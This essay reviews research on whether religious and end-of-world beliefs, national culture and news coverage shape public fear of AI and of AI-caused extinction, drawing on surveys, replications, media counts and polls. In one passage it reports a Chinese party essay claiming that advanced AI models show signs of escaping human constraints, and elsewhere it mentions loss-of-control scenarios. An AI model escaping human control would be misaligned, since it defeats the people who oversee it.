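In *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), the psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan studied whether people who expect the end of the world react differently to global dangers, including AI. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States, and a main study of 1,409 Americans. They used the pilots to develop the End of World Beliefs Scale, a questionnaire with 25 items according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet's team also asked whether humans would cause it, whether God or another supernatural force would, how much influence people thought they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad.

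The team ran the main study in mid-2025, after publishing its hypothesis and analysis plan. It recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third of them expected the world to end within their lifetime. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that by the end of the world some people mean human extinction, some mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into a utopia, and others imagine a comet destroying the planet.

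A larger and more representative survey found a similar figure for a looser question. In 2022 Pew Research Center asked 10,156 American adults whether "we are living in the end times", and 39 percent said yes. The share was 76 percent among members of historically Black Protestant churches, 63 percent among evangelicals and 23 percent among people with no religion. Only 10 percent of all adults thought Jesus would definitely or probably return during their lifetime, so many who said yes don't seem to expect Revelation's events soon.

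In Billet's study, evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to say God would cause the end of the world, and they tended to see it as a step towards something better. Nonreligious people thought it was less imminent and saw nothing good in it. But they were about as likely as believers to think humans could cause a catastrophe.

The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. People rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending 10 percent of national income, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government. The table shows how each belief was related to the answers.

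| Belief about the end of the world | People who held it more strongly |
|---|---|
| It will come soon | saw the risk as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | saw the risk as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | gave less support to extreme action |
| I have some influence over it | tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |
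| It will be a good thing | tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |

The last result puzzled the researchers, because someone who welcomes the end has little reason to fight it. They checked whether religious fundamentalism or conspiracy thinking could explain it, and neither did. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs still predicted people's responses after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism. The beliefs were modest predictors. StudyFinds reports that they accounted for about 15 percent of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16 percent in how much risk they would tolerate.

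The technological category included unregulated AI and disinformation, and about 280 people would have answered questions about it. According to the study's abstract, beliefs about the end of the world predicted responses to all five kinds of risk. Billet told DW that people who expect the end in their lifetime see dangers such as AI as more severe and want costly action to stop them. But someone who rated technological risk as severe may have been thinking about faked videos, so the result does not measure fear of superintelligence.

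The pattern fits people known for their views on AI. Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who believes the end of history is up to God, doesn't want the United States to slow down AI development. Yudkowsky expects humans to cause the end soon and wants a worldwide halt.

A pastor like Hutchinson also shows why a single measure of religiousness can mislead. Evangelicals tended to think the end was near, which went with more support for action, and that God would cause it, which went with less. These two tendencies could cancel out in a survey that measured only how religious people were, so religion would seem to make no difference.

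Age differences count against the idea that expecting the end of the world makes people afraid of AI. *Apocalypse now*, a UC Irvine news release about a study of end-of-world beliefs, reports that these beliefs generally weakened with age, except among evangelicals and Muslims. But Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* found that older adults were especially likely to be more concerned than excited. If end-of-world beliefs were the main source of everyday worry about AI, young people should worry most. Older people may have other reasons to be wary, such as using the internet less, and these could hide a smaller effect of end-of-world beliefs.

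Billet's study can't prove causation, because an unhappy childhood or a distrust of authority might lead someone both to expect the end of the world and to see global risks as severe. The study also didn't cover any religion that sees time as a cycle, such as Hinduism.

### Devout people's objections to AI

Two surveys published together in January 2026 as *God or the Machine* found that more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. The first measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second asked 411 religious Americans whether they saw AI as a threat. It also measured three things that might explain the link: how progressive people's moral views were, whether they believed that God created humans in his image, and how strongly they objected to "playing God". The paper suggests that the link may come from social identity and moral objections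 to interfering with nature.

The possible religious explanations have more to do with Genesis, the source of Pope Leo's comparison with Babel, than with Revelation. A believer who objects to AI for these reasons may see a machine as an affront to human dignity without expecting it to end the world. The result therefore favours the view that believers judge AI by their own teachings over the view that they recognise the apocalypse in it. But the three explanations did not include the Americans' beliefs about the end times, so the study can't rule out those beliefs as a cause. Everyone in the second survey was religious, so it compared more devout people with less devout ones rather than believers with atheists.

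Polish students show a similar pattern. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, cite a 2024 study by Kozak and Fel in which students with strong religious beliefs seemed more prone to fear AI than nonreligious or neutral ones. However, *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers students in Poland and the United Kingdom, reports that more religious people were more willing to trust AI. Fear and trust are different, since a person can trust a chatbot's answers and still fear what the technology will do to society. Even so, the two results show that findings depend heavily on how a question is worded.

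The link between religiosity and attitudes to conscious machines also differs between the public and AI researchers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed both groups about AI systems that have experiences of their own. Among the public, more religious people were more supportive of regulating such systems now and of banning them. Among AI researchers, more religious people were more likely to agree that governments should encourage the development and use of such systems. A likely reason is that believers who think conscious machines offend God seldom become AI researchers, so the believers who do are not typical.

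Many churchgoers worry about what AI will do to their religion. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,200 American Protestants who attended services at least once a month. In the September 2025 survey, 61 percent said they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. This included 67 percent of those with evangelical beliefs and 55 percent of the others. Lifeway counted people as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agreed with four statements, including that the Bible is the highest authority for what they believe. Forty-eight percent of Methodists were concerned, compared with more than 60 percent of both Baptists and Presbyterians.

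We can't learn much from these figures about whether churchgoers fear AI more than other people do, because Lifeway surveyed only churchgoers. The question was also about Christianity, so a churchgoer could say yes because she fears that sermons will become bland or that young people will confess to chatbots, which an atheist would have little reason to worry about.

The survey that most directly compares religious and nonreligious people found almost no difference. *What's scaring people about AI*, by Travis M., describes a study of 403 Americans done for the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025. Participants rated how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The typical person's average was 2.63. The researchers used a regression, a method that estimates what each trait adds when the others stay the same, to see which of twelve traits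 predicted concern. Being a woman and being spiritual predicted slightly more concern. Being religious, political views and knowledge of AI didn't predict concern. Together, the twelve traits explained only 8 percent of the differences in concern between people.

However, many churchgoers also call themselves spiritual, and a regression that includes both traits tests whether being religious is linked to any additional worry among equally spiritual people. It could find no link even if churchgoers as a whole were somewhat more worried than atheists. It is also possible that the people who worry are those with spiritual feelings but no church. That would fit the substitution thesis, but the published results don't separate this group.

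Spirituality was most clearly linked to concern about autonomous weapons, with a correlation of 0.25, which means the two share about 6 percent of their variation. The item closest to the fear of superintelligence, that people will hand over more and more control to AI, ranked seventh out of 16, and its links to religion and spirituality were negligible at most. The three greatest worries were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which people can read about in the news every week.

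### Believers who ask AI for advice

Some research suggests that religion makes people more open to AI. Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. They prompted some participants to think about God, then compared how willing participants were to take advice from AI or from a person. Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes some of the methods. In one experiment, people wrote about what God meant to them. In another, patients in a dentist's waiting room heard either religious or secular music. The advice was about choices such as films, investments and dental treatment.

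People who had God in mind relied less on human advisers and were more willing to consider AI. Karataş and Cutright attributed this to thoughts of God making people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes. They also tested whether people accept AI because it seems as mysterious as God and found no support for this, so on their account participants weren't treating AI as a kind of god. Cutright told the business school that people thinking about God still don't prefer AI to humans, but that the choice comes closer to 50/50.

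Thinking about God may not make people more accepting of AI in decision-making. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, repeated the five experiments that Karataş and Cutright had run online, closely following their procedures. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists the attempt as a failure. The new effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, with correlations such as 0.03 and 0.00. Karataş and Cutright replied that the effect depends on how well participants follow the instruction to think about God and on what they already think of AI. Moore and colleagues didn't repeat the other three experiments or address the original paper's data on the use of automated financial advisers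 by 53,563 people in 21 countries. Those data are not from an experiment, so something other than religion could explain them.

There is better evidence that religious people ask chatbots for moral advice more often. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, surveyed 695 Americans in two preregistered studies in 2025, asking how often they prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from a chatbot. The correlation between religious practice and seeking advice was 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people sought advice. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social class and politics.

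Most of the link between religiosity and asking chatbots for moral advice came from a general habit of seeking such advice. People who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice more often from 13 other sources, none of them religious. This habit accounted for 81 percent of the link in the first study and 66 percent in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities explained a smaller part. Religious people were also slightly more likely to see chatbots as humanlike, but this didn't explain the link after the researchers controlled for the other factors. The link was stronger among people with easy access to other advice, so believers weren't turning to chatbots for lack of anyone else to ask.

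This finding is a problem for the substitution thesis. Geraci wrote in 2024 that a world without gods has "plenty of room for substitutes". If chatbots were replacing priests, people without a priest should ask them for moral advice most often, but Zheng and colleagues found the opposite. A defender of the thesis can reasonably reply that asking a chatbot whether to forgive a sister is very different from expecting a superintelligence to abolish death, but the thesis still lacks evidence from the general public.

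### Why both results can be true

A religious person can dislike what AI is doing to the world and still use it. In Lifeway's survey of churchgoers, for example, 61 percent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, and 44 percent saw nothing wrong with their pastor using it to help prepare a sermon. These figures add up to 105 percent, so at least 5 percent of churchgoers must have held both views, and the true share is probably larger.

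The surveys also ask about different parts of religion. Belief that God made humans in his image could make a person wary of machines that imitate humans. A habit of seeking guidance could lead the same person to consult a chatbot. Trust that God controls the end of the world could make her less willing to support drastic action against AI, even if she disliked the technology. Because these can push her answers in different directions, a researcher who combines them into one measure of "religiosity" may find a positive correlation, a negative one or none, depending on the question.

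Politics and race also make it harder to tell whether religion itself makes people fear AI. Palm and colleagues cite research in which conservatives distrusted AI more, and in the United States religious people tend to be conservative. They also cite a survey in which Black Americans were more concerned than white Americans that AI would increase discrimination in health care. Black Americans are also the most likely to say that humanity is living in the end times. A survey could easily link belief in the end times to worry about AI when the worry is really about discrimination.

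AI may also affect religious belief. Palm and colleagues describe research by Jackson and colleagues (2023) that used survey data from 68 countries and found that exposure to automation may reduce religious belief, while exposure to science has little or no effect. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, the team also reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about advances in either AI or other sciences. Those who read about AI became less sure of their religion, at least for a time. The researchers suspected that people see AI, like God, as working outside the laws of nature.

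This could produce a link between religion and dislike of AI even if religion didn't cause the dislike. Suppose people who work with AI every day gradually pray less, while people who avoid it keep their faith. A survey would then find that the devout are less comfortable with AI, but only because comfort with AI had made the others less devout. The chatbot results don't fit this explanation, since the most religious people asked chatbots for advice most often. An experiment that changes people's view of AI for a few minutes can't show what years of using it will do.

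Among ordinary people, believers and unbelievers differ little in how much they fear AI, though the devout sometimes worry somewhat more. This is weak evidence that church teaching influences those fears. It also counts against the broad version of the substitution thesis, that anyone without a religion is likely to transfer religious fear to AI. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that a few former believers, such as Torres, have done so.

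### Comparing countries

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries. Across those countries, a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited. The more excited group was not the largest in any country. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half of adults were more concerned than excited. Pew found that the figure in the United States had reached 52 percent by June 2026.

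All five countries have a Christian past, but this is weak evidence for Geraci because about 18 of the 25 countries that Pew surveyed have one. Five countries picked at random from the list would all have a Christian past about one time in six. The five also differ widely in how religious they are today. Brazil is devout, while Australia is one of the more secular countries in the survey. Geraci could accept this, because he thinks the story survives in the culture after people stop going to church.

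Japan is Geraci's main evidence that a different religious past produces a different attitude. Shinto, the country's native religion, holds that a sacred power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and rivers, and in people and the things they make. He quotes Minoru Asada, a professor of mechanical engineering at Osaka University, who says that Japanese people think "everything has a mind, everything has a soul". They can therefore see a robot as a friend or partner and not just a machine.

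Buddhism has a similar idea. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a Buddha. Geraci warns against making too much of this, because Mori thinks the Buddha-nature is in everything and has denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. But the idea gives robots a place in the Buddhist story of salvation.

As evidence, Geraci notes that in 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it. When factories brought in their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers offered flowers. Few Japanese people would call themselves Shintoists, but Geraci cites the scholar Ian Reader's observation that people in Japan absorb religious ideas from their society without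 recognising them as religious.

The factory rituals may be weaker evidence than they seem. Japanese companies commonly ask Shinto priests to bless new buildings, and Geraci himself mentions annual rites for printing blocks, so a ceremony for a robot might be ordinary courtesy towards new equipment. But this partly supports his argument, because it suggests that robots fit easily into an existing category of useful objects that deserve respect.

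A more serious problem is that Geraci's examples are about robots as companions and fellow workers. They explain why Japanese people might not fear robots for being humanlike, but superintelligence frightens people for a different reason. Someone who would happily share a workshop with a robot might still be terrified of a machine that could outthink every government.

Reader's point also makes the explanation hard to test. If people can hold Shinto ideas without knowing it, a survey can't find those people by asking about religion. A researcher could instead ask whether people think objects have spirits, and see whether those who say yes worry less about AI than other Japanese people of the same age and education.

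### Income and growth

Countries differ in much more than religion. Pew found that people with less education and people who use the internet less were particularly likely to be concerned about AI. But the United States and Australia, where concern is among the highest in the survey, are also among the richest countries in it, so money and schooling can't affect concern between countries in the way they seem to within them.

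Growth may matter more than wealth. People whose families have become much richer within twenty years, while factories and mobile phones spread around them, have more reason to expect the next technology to help than people whose wages have stood still while technology advanced. This fits Italy, where income per person has barely grown since 2000, Greece, whose economy shrank by about a quarter after the 2008 financial crisis, and Brazil, which has had long periods of weak growth. It fits the United States and Australia less well, because both have grown more steadily. Americans may doubt that they will get a fair share of the gains, but that is a separate explanation.

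Awareness of AI also varies, and people who have never heard of it can hardly be worried about it. In the median country, 34 percent of adults had heard or read a lot about AI and 14 percent had heard nothing.

Religion's effect on attitudes to AI is hard to isolate because poorer countries are generally more religious than richer ones. If a poll found that religious countries were more relaxed about AI, the cause could be fast growth or a lack of information rather than religion. The United States is also hard to interpret, since it is unusually religious for a rich country and has the largest AI industry. Religion, wealth and company promotion would all predict a strong reaction there.

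Comparing countries that are alike in most respects except religion would help show whether religion affects fear of AI. Japan and Italy come close, since both are rich, with old populations and economies that have grown slowly for decades. Pew surveyed both, and only Italy was among the five most worried countries. The comparison favours a cultural explanation over an economic one. But Japan also has a shortage of workers, which makes machines more welcome, and it has comics full of friendly robots. One pair of countries can't show which of these matters most.

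### An extinction warning from an atheist party

China is another test of the Christian explanation, because the ruling Communist Party is officially atheist and the country has never had a Christian majority. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language about existential risk that such an authoritative Chinese outlet had used.

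The essay doesn't show that the fear arose independently in China. "Intelligence explosion" is I. J. Good's phrase, and a defender of Geraci could argue that Chinese officials took on a Christian story along with the technical argument. Löwith would have gone further, since he thought Marxism was a secular version of Christian hope. But Marx's account of history ends with the workers' victory and includes no threat to everyone's survival. The simplest reading is that the technical argument can persuade people with no Christian upbringing, as any other argument about a dangerous technology can.

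The party also has political reasons to publish such a warning. It claims the right to control powerful technologies, and a machine that escapes human control would escape the party's control too. The essay is therefore better evidence of what China's leaders want officials to take seriously than of what ordinary Chinese people fear.

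## Does news coverage make people worry about extinction?

Religion explains little of the difference between people who fear AI and people who don't, so news coverage is another possible cause to examine. Critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt argue that publishers favour extinction stories because frightening articles attract readers, and that these stories have made the public afraid. If they are right, AI news should focus heavily on extinction, extinction stories should get more clicks than other stories, and people who read them should stay worried. Researchers have counted the stories and measured readers' reactions within minutes, but they know much less about clicks and almost nothing about whether the worry lasts.

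### How much AI news mentions extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the broadest count. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out 16,312 articles that reported a harm or danger and to sort the harms and dangers into categories. An article that covers several kinds of harm counts under each.

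| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation, unstable financial markets | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, violent or sexual content | 8.3% |
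| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, damage from mining | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential danger, which is less than 3 percent of everything the team collected. Even that figure overstates the coverage of extinction, because the category includes wars that AI might start, and an article only had to mention the danger to be counted. But the team could read only about a quarter of the articles on its list, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so the count leaves out much of the paywalled press. An average over nearly three years also hides peaks such as the weeks around the extinction statement of May 2023. GPT-4o also made sorting errors, putting 155 of the 1,060 harms that the researchers checked in a plainly wrong category.

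A much smaller Swedish count had a similar result. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classified 74 articles by hand and put nine in a "risk" category, which includes warnings of extinction, compared with 16 about ethics and 10 about regulation.

News coverage gives much more space to the dangers of AI in general than to extinction, and coverage of those dangers has grown. The Wall Street Journal devoted 0.31 percent of its articles to the risks of AI in 2016 and 7.70 percent in 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2022, according to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026). *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles containing language about danger rose from 37.7 percent before the chatbot's release to 44.8 percent after it, and that language about warnings became up to three times as common. But a warning in an article about AI may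 be about cheating in exams, so these figures can't show how often journalists wrote about human extinction.

They also don't show that journalists treat AI more harshly than other subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 that came up in a search for "AI" but were mainly about something else. The articles came from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and two language models judged each article's tone and the moral of its story. In North America, 33.1 percent of the AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8 percent of the others.

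North American articles drew a cautionary moral more often than articles elsewhere, by about 15 percentage points. The gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for the darker tone of North American news. Americans therefore read a more worrying account of AI than Indians do, but mostly because their news is more worrying in general.

Studies of leading newspapers also find little doom in their coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) finds that three American dailies stress everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on The New York Times, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* up to September 2023, which found their reporting more critical than people had assumed. Some critics have the opposite complaint to Weiss-Blatt's. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage,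 often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* acknowledges that some articles come with a picture of the Terminator, but argues that reporters too often accept the industry's promises.

In the 27-country count, right-wing outlets mentioned existential danger more often than left-wing outlets did, in 9.1 percent of their articles about harm compared with 6.8 percent. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined US coverage in more detail. When left-wing outlets wrote about AI safety, they described unreliable systems whose safeguards break easily, whereas right-wing outlets wrote about machines "annihilat[ing] humankind". Even so, right-wing outlets wrote most often about the misuse of AI, including the fear that the government would make it "woke".

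Both counts end in October 2024, nearly two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made extinction front-page news. The share must have been higher in September 2026, though probably only for some weeks.

### Whether doom wins clicks

A small share of the articles could still have a large share of the readers. The best evidence that bad news attracts people comes from Upworthy, an American website known for its emotional headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story and the site showed them to visitors at random, so any difference in clicks came from the headline. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 of these versions, which had 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent. If 1,500 out of 100,000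 visitors would click on a headline, one more negative word would bring in about 35 more.

These headlines were not about AI, and Upworthy ran its tests years before ChatGPT existed. Words expressing sadness brought more clicks, but words expressing fear brought slightly fewer. If AI news works the same way, an article about a bereaved mother might get more clicks than one about human extinction.

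Search data fit this guess. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the first international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that families linked to chatbots.

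By September 9, 2026, Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A warning of extinction can therefore attract attention, at least when it comes with a resignation and an accusation against an employer. But a view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen. Coxon published the post himself, so no editor chose it for its clicks, and newspapers covered it only after it had spread widely. A publisher could test the commercial argument by giving the same AI article two headlines, one about extinction and one about jobs, and comparing the clicks.

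### What people say just after reading a warning

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest experiments on this subject, with 10,800 people in three rounds between February and June 2024. Of these, 1,500 lived in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

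The extinction headlines raised concern. On a five-point scale, people who read them rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first round and 0.25 points higher in the third. A difference of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point while the others' ratings stay the same. The third round also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

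Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second round, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result. The difference didn't reappear in the third and largest round. Every group still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

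The experiments can't settle the version of this worry that Jack Stilgoe and AlgorithmWatch hold, which is about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It is harder for a parliamentary committee to legislate on two problems at once than for a reader to worry about both.

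Longer texts have larger effects, at least when they are about everyday harms. In an experiment in May 2024, 877 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, 829 read a matching article on its benefits, and 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life. The article on risks lowered the rating by 0.80 points, while the article on benefits raised it by 0.40. The article on risks also made people more supportive of federal regulation and less trusting of science in general, while the article on benefits changed neither.

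This is good evidence that a negative article changes people's views more than a positive one. But the negative article described mistakes, surveillance and pupils who might never learn to write, not extinction. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page, though many newspaper readers spend less time than that on an article.

An earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021) did mention extinction. It showed some people a single sentence saying that AI "could spell the end of humanity", together with other dangers. Of those people, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of people who saw no message.

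Real news items seem to have a larger effect. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, showed 350 Americans one item each about AI as a threat to humanity, from *TIME*, *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or Fox News. People rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after. The average increase ranged from 0.7 points for a Fox News video to 1.5 points for *The Economist* and CNN. The average estimate of the chance of extinction also rose, and it rose most, by 11 percentage points, among readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*.

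The nonprofit suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust. But only about 50 people saw each item, so the ranking of the outlets could easily change in a second test. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. People who rate their concern before and after reading an alarming article can guess what the researchers hope to see.

### A control argument about music

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran an informal survey, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out humanity or take away most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the chance again. Ten of the arguments were serious. The eleventh was a control, which the survey introduced in the same way but which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

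In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Two serious arguments raised estimates less than the argument about music did, and readers found the music argument more compelling than most of the others. Much of the change therefore probably came from noise or from a wish to be agreeable.

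People's estimates depended on whether they also saw counterarguments. In the first round, each argument came with a list of objections. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve didn't change them. When the researchers removed the objections, the estimates went up slightly instead. Outside an experiment, people who read a warning often see someone mock it soon afterwards, so experiments that show only the warning probably exaggerate the effect of newspapers on their readers.

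The least persuasive argument was that experts take the danger seriously. Its example of a chance of extinction that experts accept was 5 percent, but half of the participants had started with an estimate of 11 percent or more. A commenter on the survey suggested that some of them may have found 5 percent reassuring. The same commenter doubted that the typical person really expects an 11 percent chance of extinction, since the world would look quite different if people did. Someone who gives that estimate but keeps planning for retirement may be expressing vague unease rather than making a forecast.

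### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested the effect of an hour-long event, a much stronger exposure than a headline. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after the event.

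People typically put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human power at 40 to 60 percent before the event and 60 to 80 percent afterwards. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9. But 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, while 29 went up and 6 went down.

The effect was strongest among people who knew least. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Newcomers may have had the most to learn. Experts may also have recognised weak points that newcomers missed, but two people are too few to support that.

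These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their starting estimates were about ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers typically gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. The Harvard respondents were also told to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which would push estimates up. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. The study shows that an hour with a capable advocate can shift an interested person's estimate somewhat, but it provides little evidence about how headlines affect people who scroll past them.

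All these experiments measured opinions in the same session or on the same evening, with no later follow-up, so they cannot show that a warning leaves anyone worried for long. The effect of one headline might fade within hours. The effect of daily headlines might build over a year, or readers might get used to them. An experiment could test this by sending people a news digest for several months, with extinction stories in only some versions, and surveying them well after the last issue.

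### Worry and action

Even lasting worry doesn't necessarily lead people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues want a public movement for AI regulation, but they argue that extinction is a bad subject to build one on, for three reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death and become defensive when reminded of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. And they engage most with things they can connect to their own lives, which is impossible with an event that has never happened.

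Nuclear war is a counterexample, since it also threatens everyone but did produce a mass movement. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, affected public opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. People have no comparable images or memories of a disaster caused by AI.

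An October 2025 study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The themes were jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. The messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Only people aged 18 to 24 ranked it as high as fourth.

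The method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether a message about extinction is better than no message. It's also unclear how well three messages represent a whole theme. One odd message, about an AI therapist who made a patient doubt reality, lowered the mental health average. Still, the result agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that present harms concern people most, and it goes against the idea that extinction is the danger the public is most easily persuaded to fear.

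Events in September 2026 make the argument look less secure. In a Politico poll that month, 48 percent of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent wanted it to continue, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, which the polls didn't measure.

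### American opinion since 2021

In Pew surveys, 37 percent of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 38 percent said so in December 2022. The share jumped to 52 percent by August 2023 and has hardly changed since, at 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026.

Almost the whole rise therefore happened within about nine months of ChatGPT's release. The pause letter, the extinction statement and *TIME*'s cover on the end of humanity all appeared in those months, so press coverage could explain the rise, but so could people's surprise at a machine that could write their essays. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys suggest that fear of extinction was only a small part of the rise. When the nonprofit asked people to name three things that could wipe out humanity in the next century, 6.9 percent mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12.3 percent in April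 2023.

The press theory fits the years after 2023 less well. The Wall Street Journal's figures show that coverage of AI's dangers kept growing, but Pew's measure of concern stayed level. Perhaps everyone the news could worry was already worried. If not, the amount of coverage matters less than critics of the press suppose.

Well before 2026, many people expressed concern about extinction when asked. In July 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the extinction statement, according to a YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite. But few people thought of the subject unprompted. In a June 2025 survey by Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

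### The polls of September 2026

Coxon's resignation led to a burst of polling. Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, conducted from September 13 to 15, found that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk of this and 26 percent a moderate one. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) fairly describes these results. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered the same poll, but the word "terrified" came from the headline. The largest of the three groups had chosen "moderate", and a person can see a moderate risk without feeling terror. The headline dramatised a fear that the poll had already found.

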